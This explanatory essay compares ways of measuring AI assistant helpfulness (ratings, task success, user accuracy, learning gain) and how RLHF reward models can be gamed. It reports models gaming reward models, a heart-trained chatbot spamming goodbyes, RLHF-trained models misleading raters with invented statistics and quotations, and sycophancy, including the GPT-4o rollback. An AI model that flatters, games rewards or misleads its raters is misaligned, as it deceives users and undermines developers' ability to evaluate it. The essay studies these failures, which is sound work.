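# Measuring AI helpfulness by what users understand instead of how satisfied they are

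## Four ways to measure whether an assistant helped

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The companies that build assistants want them to be helpful, and they need a number they can use to judge whether a new version helps more than the old one. They can't measure helpfulness directly, because it depends on what the person wanted, what they now believe or can do, and how they would have fared without the answer, and very little of this appears in a chat log. So developers measure a proxy, something they hope rises and falls with helpfulness.

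*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper on training assistants, describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions. It defines a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task, but its main metric is how often paid labellers prefer the model's output. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers had not written the requests and might misread what the user intended. OpenAI has since named other proxies. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives less weight to time spent and clicks than to whether people leave having done what they came for, and whether they come back. Return visits are easy to count but ambiguous, since both satisfied users and those who never learned to manage alone will return. *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), written for finance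 chiefs, proposes measuring "work accomplished".

### Who, when, and with or without the assistant

A *user rating* is any judgement a reader makes of a response, such as a thumbs-up, a star score, or a choice between two answers. The reader usually gives it immediately after reading. That reader may be the person who asked the question or, as with InstructGPT, a contractor.

*Task success* is the quality or speed of work done while the assistant is available, such as the grade an essay gets or whether a program runs. It measures the person and the assistant together, so the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

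*Downstream user accuracy* measures whether the user's beliefs or decisions are correct after the conversation. A researcher asks what the user now believes about the matter they raised, or observes what they decide, and compares that with the truth. The user may no longer have access to the assistant by then, but can still remember its answer.

*Learning gain* is how much a person's score improves between a test taken before using the assistant and one taken afterwards without it. The second score alone measures *unassisted performance*, or how well the person does without the assistant. If the researcher waits some weeks before giving the second test, it measures *retention*, and if its problems are unlike those the person practised, it measures *transfer*.

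Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, used this design with people who were learning to solve competition mathematics problems with a chatbot. Each session ran in a fixed order: test, conversation, second test, ratings. They computed the gain as a share of the improvement still open to the learner:

gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Someone who goes from 4 to 7 out of 10 scores 0.5, and so does someone who goes from 8 to 9, because the score is the marks gained divided by the marks they could have gained. This keeps people who start high from looking like poor learners, but it also makes a single lucky mark count three times as much for someone who starts at 8 as for someone who starts at 4.

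Measurements of this kind are rare even for tools built to teach. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of tutoring systems that run on language models. Seventy-six provided evidence at or above the level of teaching quality, as judged by people or programs. Ten measured learning in real learners, and one measured transfer or delayed retention. These are not failure rates, because some of the studies never set out to show that anyone learned, but it would be surprising if evaluations of general-purpose assistants did better.

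### One question, three assistants

Suppose a person tests positive for a disease and asks an assistant what that means. One person in a hundred has the disease. The test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Counting is the easiest way to find the answer. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. That makes about 98 positive results, 9 of them correct, so the person's chance of having the disease is 9/98, or about 9%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same figure: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

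Professionals get this badly wrong. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, asked 160 gynaecologists the same question about breast cancer, using the same numbers. Sixty per cent thought the chance was between 80% and 90%, and 19% thought it was 1%.

Suppose a hundred people use each of three assistants. A direct assistant replies that the chance is about 9% and that a follow-up test would help settle the matter. A reassuring assistant warmly writes that the chance is still 1%, because only 1% of people have the disease, and that there is nothing to follow up. This is the mistake that 19% of the gynaecologists made. A coaching assistant asks the user to picture 1,000 people, work out how many in each group would test positive, and do the division. The scores below are invented.

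| Measure | Direct | Reassuring | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| User rating, out of 10, straight after the reply | 8.1 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Task success: correct figure entered on a form within three minutes, chat open | 97% | 2% | 70% |
| Downstream user accuracy: right about their own result the next day, chat closed | 85% | 4% | 85% |
| Learning gain: correct on a new problem, before and after, chat closed | 10% → 12% | 10% → 8% | 10% → 40% |

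The reassuring assistant gets the highest ratings because its users feel relieved and can't see the error. (Engagement can be similarly misleading with real learners: Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system that engaged students more than reading did but had no significant short-term advantage in learning.) The direct assistant has the highest task success because some of the coached users run out of time. The next day, the direct assistant's users and the coached users are equally right about their own result, so a researcher who stopped there would call the two assistants equally good.

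Users who remember only the answer and users who remember the method would both pass if asked the original question again, so telling them apart requires a new problem. Suppose a different disease affects 2% of people, and its test catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 16 are true positives and 49 are false positives, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is 16/65, or about 25%. A user who remembers to picture 1,000 people can work this out, but one who remembers only "nine per cent" from the original question gets it wrong.

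*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 577 medical students before and after an hour's training in turning percentages into counts of people. The problems were about poisonous mushrooms and choir members, so the students had no medical answer to repeat. Correct answers rose from 36% to 64% on the problem stated in percentages, and from 68% to 89% on the one stated in counts. Putting the numbers in a clearer form did about as much as the hour of teaching, although the problem in counts may also have been slightly easier. But a clearer form helps only while somebody else supplies it. An assistant that converts percentages into counts for users may help them understand one result well without teaching them how to interpret the next.

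Counting doesn't always work either. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which performance averaged about 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities, so even with counts, roughly three in four people got the wrong answer. A coaching assistant that never checks the user's arithmetic could easily do worse than one that just gives the figure.

Learning gain is not the right measure for every request. A worried patient may want only the number, while a medical student who gets only the number has lost a chance to practise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its assistant to behave, treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it.

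### What counts as a change in understanding

To tell whether an assistant changed what someone understands, a researcher needs to measure the person's understanding before and after using it, and estimate what would have happened without it. Without the first measurement, a user who already knew the answer would be counted as a success. The second has to be taken without the assistant's help, or it will measure what the assistant knows instead of what the user understands.

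The third requirement is the easiest for studies to skip. People learn from seeing a test twice, they look things up, and some would have worked out the answer if given ten minutes. Researchers usually account for this with a control group. They randomly assign some people to a leaflet, a web search or nothing, and subtract that group's improvement from the improvement of people who used the assistant. In the invented example, the coached users went from 10% to 40% correct. If people with a leaflet went from 10% to 25%, the assistant added 15 points over the leaflet, which is half of the 30 points its users gained.

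Feufel and colleagues had no control group, and their students saw the same two questions twice within a couple of hours. They argue that seeing the questions once before could hardly explain gains of 20 to 30 points on a kind of problem that many doctors get wrong. That is plausible, but a control group would have let them measure the effect of repetition. Lee and colleagues instead had each participant work with three different assistants on different problems, rotating which assistant was paired with which problem. This design shows which assistant taught more, but not whether any of them taught more than a textbook.

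### Comparing versions and training them

Developers use these measures to evaluate models and to train them, and the two uses have very different requirements. Evaluation compares versions of a model using an average over a sample of people. It can take weeks, and the sample can be modest. Each of the four comparisons in the study by Lee and colleagues had about 60 participants. The usual training methods need a score for each response the model tries out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training samples so many responses that asking people about each one would cost too much. A test of learning that takes an hour per person is therefore feasible for evaluation but not, in that form, for training.

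User ratings came to dominate training because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this difficulty for them. Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in three steps. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to copy them. Labellers then ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it towards responses that the second model scored highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of this assistant, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside imitation of good examples and training on problems whose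 answers a program can check, and credits it mainly with teaching style and preferences that are hard to put into rules.

The model that predicts preferences is the *reward model*. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Only differences between these numbers mean anything:

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller picks A, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make these probabilities fit people's choices. The fit is loose, partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers whose choices were not in their training data.

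An imperfect score is good enough for many purposes until people optimise it. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure people optimise tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward also reflects something spurious, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound in ordinary use. But a model that maximises it will always give the rare third answer, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the model does earn more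 reward, even on new examples, but the reward doesn't quite match the goal.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. In one method, the assistant writes many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward from the smaller model. The gold score for this method followed d(α − βd), where d grows with how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises until d = α/2β, then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β. They chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted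 the results for up to 60,000.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, log M, where M is the number of human comparisons, and the permitted movement away from the original model. As long as log M is the smaller, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Their theory assumes that the quality of responses follows a bell curve, but the formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

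Both experiments concern the gap between a reward model and the rater it predicts. More comparisons cannot close the second gap, between the rater's opinion and whether the user got any help. Even a flawless reward model trained on the invented ratings above would still pick the reassuring assistant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained model against fresh human judgements, along with safety tests and adversarial prompts. Fresh judgements will expose a model that has merely gamed its reward model, but not a wrong answer that people like. Ouyang and colleagues used labellers' preferences both to train InstructGPT and as the main test of it, though they also tested truthfulness separately.

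Training on the other measures would encourage different behaviour. Training on task success favours the direct assistant, which in tutoring risks a known problem called answer leakage. Adak and colleagues describe simulated tutoring in which a stronger reward for solving the problem immediately made the tutor give away more solutions. Training on learning gain would favour the coaching assistant, if developers could get the score. But the score arrives only after the whole conversation, perhaps weeks later, and is a single noisy number for a dozen replies, so the developer still has to work out which replies helped the user learn.

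## User ratings and what they reward

User ratings avoid this delay because people give them while they are still reading. Each rating also applies to one reply, which makes it easier to work out what the user was reacting to. This is still a guess, because someone who taps a heart at the end of a long chat may be grateful for something they read ten minutes earlier.

### From a click to a reward

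Most chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some let people attach an emoji to a reply, but few people use them. For *UXBench*, a test of how well models predict users' reactions, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button, about one for every 600 conversations.

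Hong and colleagues found many more signs in what users did next. Users repeated their question 10,337 times, rephrased it 4,773 times, complained 199 times and dismissed the answer 187 times. The researchers also counted 756 cases of skimming, where the user's next message came within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. The limit is therefore 15 seconds for a 100-character reply and 30 seconds for any reply over 200 characters. These signals are ambiguous, because someone may repeat a request for a poem either because the first one was bad or because they enjoyed it and want another.

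Other developers ask for a vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, read replies from two models and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into scores. It gives each response a strength, e^r, and assumes that A's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is another way of writing the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model, a logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). Training reduces −log P for the response the person picked. Each vote raises that response's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − P, so a vote changes the scores little if P was high and a lot if P was low. The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each lead is 1, the leads add up to 2, and the predicted share preferring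 A to C is 88%.

One weakness is that everyone shares a single scale. Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering reply and 40% prefer a plain one. The flattering reply's fitted lead in r is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which describes the split accurately. But an assistant that maximises r will flatter everyone, including the 40% who prefer a plain reply.

A thumbs-up rates one response on its own, so developers train a reward model to predict the click itself, setting its probability to 1 / (1 + e^−r), where r is the model's score for the response. But a cheerful user may give any response a thumbs-up, and the model may learn to recognise cheerful users. Comparing two responses prevents this because both answer the same request, so the request can't explain which one the user prefers.

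Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They took a public set of paired preferences, kept one reply at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on the single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on pairs. But because they kept replies at random, the request didn't help predict the label. In real traffic it often does, so the loss in accuracy is probably larger.

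### Meta's training on Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues at Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were associated with return visits. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%.

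They built a reward model from a million conversations, 100,000 of them with a heart. Collecting that many hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million replies, so few organisations could repeat the exercise. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. It also compared whole assistants well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

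Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger assistant. At each step the assistant wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. All three versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from trained annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

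| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts. The moderate version's 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies, and was calculated as if prompts were independent, even though one person may send many.

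Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss on any one reply, but it is an average over all replies, while the extra hearts came from fewer than 3 in 10,000.

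The trained assistants wrote more cheerfully and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the aggressive version sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

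### The case for ratings

Ratings in general have more advantages than hearts, which are an unusually emotional signal. They cost almost nothing to collect and cover every topic people bring up, including those with no correct answer, such as how to write a wedding toast. Han and colleagues also point out that contractors working from a rulebook may not want what users want.

Ratings also contain information that is hard to get any other way. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to guess whether users had liked or disliked each of 2,000 replies, split evenly between the two. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the liked replies but only 61.5% of the disliked ones, and every other model also did better on the liked replies. A smaller model trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72.4% of the disliked replies. The most common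 fault was wordiness, and the reader is surely the best judge of that. The most common virtue among the liked replies was an accurate answer, so users do reward accuracy when they can see it.

Relying on ratings also respects users' own judgement. A developer who overrides the ratings is deciding for users what is good for them, and should have a reason. One good reason is that the users had no way of knowing whether the answer was right.

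### When the rater cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate what raters approve of from what is correct. The design is still worth knowing, but the results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small even then, with 7 billion parameters, and a later review found serious faults in the training code.

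In the reading task, an assistant chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

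Wen and colleagues knew which of the assistant's answers were correct. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the answer to each reading question, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, 34 on average. They could therefore measure separately, before and after RLHF, how often the assistant was correct, how often raters thought it was, and how often the raters were wrong.

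They trained the reading assistant with two rewards. The "general" reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the "task-specific" one on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

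| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. On the reading task, where guessing would give an error rate of 50%, the raters did hardly better than chance after the assistant was trained with the general reward, and worse with the task-specific reward. They were still trying, using the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained assistant's programs. But the trained assistant argued more persuasively. It invented relevant-looking statistics and quotations, and it stuck to one answer where the earlier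 version sometimes defended both. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues retrained the assistants, rewarding only correctness. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters approved far fewer wrong answers than they had when the assistants were trained on the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, training had not rewarded good explanations, so the assistant's explanations were unconvincing and raters often chose "not sure". A developer who looked only at approval would have seen little or no improvement, even though the assistants were correct more often.

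In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the size of the effect in the table is not a reliable guide to ordinary RLHF. The error rates before RLHF should be less affected, since they don't depend on it. Before RLHF, raters under time pressure misjudged about four in ten answers to reading questions.

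### When the rating comes before the consequences

A patient who reads a reassuring reply can't know at the time that they will need treatment in six months. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks that might leave people worse off in ways they would not notice at the time: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the assistant make a personal decision or write a personal message for them. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false belief, was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

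Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to have a thumbs-up.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Their ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its moral judgement, often because those users said they regretted it. For example, some had sent a message that the assistant drafted and then felt that it wasn't really from them. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, because people who are convinced of one usually have no complaint.

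This evidence is observational. The people who leave ratings are not typical users, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also want to defer to an assistant, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. The researchers then selected replies using a reward model of the same size, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of harmful replies, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users apparently did, nor did much to filter them out. Wen and colleagues reported a stronger effect in a far less capable model, although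 the two experiments measured different things.

### When people reward agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an assistant to agree with users, flatter them or avoid contradicting them when an independent view would serve them better. Several experiments have tested whether people reward it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

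People also choose sycophantic assistants when they can compare. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A single overall rating would not distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice.

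Users seem to reward praise only up to a point, however. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested researcher-written replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the praise became excessive. The fall was somewhat smaller for some of the personal conflicts.

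Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to explain why some comparisons show a strong preference for agreement and others don't. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version's final answers were 81.9% correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

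Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. It also scored lower than all the others for respect, and lower than the baseline for trust. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline, which already tended to agree with users. On one set of two-answer questions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. A sycophantic assistant may therefore seem much more popular when compared with a blunt assistant than with an ordinary one.

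In a separate experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good across versions, although the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions but approval in policy discussions, where there was often no right answer, so their results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. They also didn't separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of how the assistant disagreed. The objective version may simply have seemed cold, in which case a warmer assistant could be just as accurate without losing approval. Studies that test and survey the same people about the same conversation can better measure how far ratings and accuracy diverge.

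### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its assessment an early one, so the thumbs data probably contributed but has not been shown to be the only cause.

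Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests included thumbs and side-by-side preferences among their measures, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in them. The users' approval is harder to reconcile with the finding that people mark down excessive praise. The results may differ because participants in that experiment judged replies to prepared scenarios, and flattery may be harder to notice when it is about oneself.

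OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people later, once they have seen how things turned out, should reveal messages they regret sending but is less likely to reveal false beliefs they still hold.

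## Task success with the assistant, and performance without it

Measures of task success don't rely on what the user has noticed, as even a rating given months later does. Whether a program passes its tests or an answer to a fractions problem is right doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the assistant that helped.

The easiest way to score task success is to test the model alone on a set of problems and count the correct answers. This requires no users, so developers can do it for every new version. But it leaves out what users do, such as forgetting to mention a detail or misreading the reply. Scoring people as they work with the model includes this behavior, but researchers have to recruit them. Researchers can also time the work, because an assistant that lets people produce the same result in half the time has helped too.

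Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales 30 minutes to write three short functions in C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Automated tests marked each function out of five. ChatGPT could solve all three tasks when given the full instructions, so it would presumably have scored close to 100% on its own. The 29 students who used it averaged 89%, partly because several did not paste in the full instructions or the starter code. The 26 students with Google averaged 69%. The ChatGPT group averaged about 16 minutes and the Google group 24, so the ChatGPT group earned marks nearly twice as fast.

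Automated marking keeps the rater's mood out of the score, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide what the tests check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. Automated marking also doesn't work for the many requests that have no test.

The ChatGPT group's 89% also combines students who worked in two very different ways. Fifteen of the 29 copied the task into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Another student asked ChatGPT for hints and questions instead of solutions, got stuck in repetitive exchanges, and ran out of time before the third task. Bergh and Vassar excluded everyone who had not attempted that task, so the results omit the only student they describe as using ChatGPT as a tutor.

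### Taking the assistant away

Bergh and Vassar then hid the code and asked the students ten questions about the tasks. Three markers, who did not know which group each student was in, scored the answers. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. When asked the same questions two days later, the groups scored 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group had therefore learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group.

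This test favours the Google group, since many in the ChatGPT group were answering questions about code they had not written. A student can forget one function and still be able to write another, but Bergh and Vassar did not test this with a new programming problem. The Google group also spent about 50% longer on the tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking harder from that of looking at the code for longer.

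In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and ending with ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so users only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three new problems alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

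The second trial repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each session took about 15 minutes.

| On the last three problems, without AI | Fractions, first trial | Fractions, second trial | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, by people who had had AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
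| Solved, by people who had not | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, by people who had had AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, by people who had not | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by asking it. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the practice and removed similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Since the second trial was also the largest, 6 points is the best estimate for fractions.

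Lost practice is a simpler explanation for the result than damage to people's abilities, which the word "hurts" in the title may suggest. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems and many of the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues accept lost practice as the minimum their results show. Some people may also have been discouraged when the assistant was removed. In the second trial the control group lost a sidebar too, but theirs contained only solutions they had already seen. Nobody tested the participants again later, so the study does not show how long the effect lasted.

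How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%. They had practised alone, like the control group, but did 12 points better, so the difference must come from the kind of people they were or from chance. Either could also explain part of the shortfall among people who asked for answers, although all the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

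*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic test, a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions each (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In every session, pupils first practised and then took a test without help. During practice, one group had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had only notes and a textbook.

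GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, relative to the group with no AI. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group with no AI, and the GPT Tutor group roughly matched it. Practice marks therefore ranked the two tools correctly, but did not show that GPT Base was worse than no AI or that pupils learned no more with GPT Tutor than without it. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, had expected GPT Tutor to do better, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. Some purpose-built tutors have improved learning in other trials.

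Several smaller studies have found no loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with Codex, an early code-writing model, took a test without it a day later. They scored 61% on writing code, compared with 63% for beginners who had trained without it, and both groups scored about 60% on modifying code. On a later test the Codex group was ahead by 9 and 13 points, but both differences could be due to chance. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with and without access to ChatGPT did not differ significantly in their total scores on questions about programming concepts after one assignment, and students with access scored higher after another. These studies are too small to rule out a modest loss, but they make it unlikely that using an assistant always prevents people from learning.

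*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tried changing students' habits instead of the assistant. Two groups in a summer statistics course in Tehran practised with the same model, but only one was trained and reminded each week to ask for reasoning and single steps before answers. Guided use showed no consistent advantage in practice scores, but students whose chats followed the guidance tended to do better on quizzes taken without help. The result is promising but tentative, because only 37 students remained in the analysis and more motivated students may have been more likely to follow the guidance.

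### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

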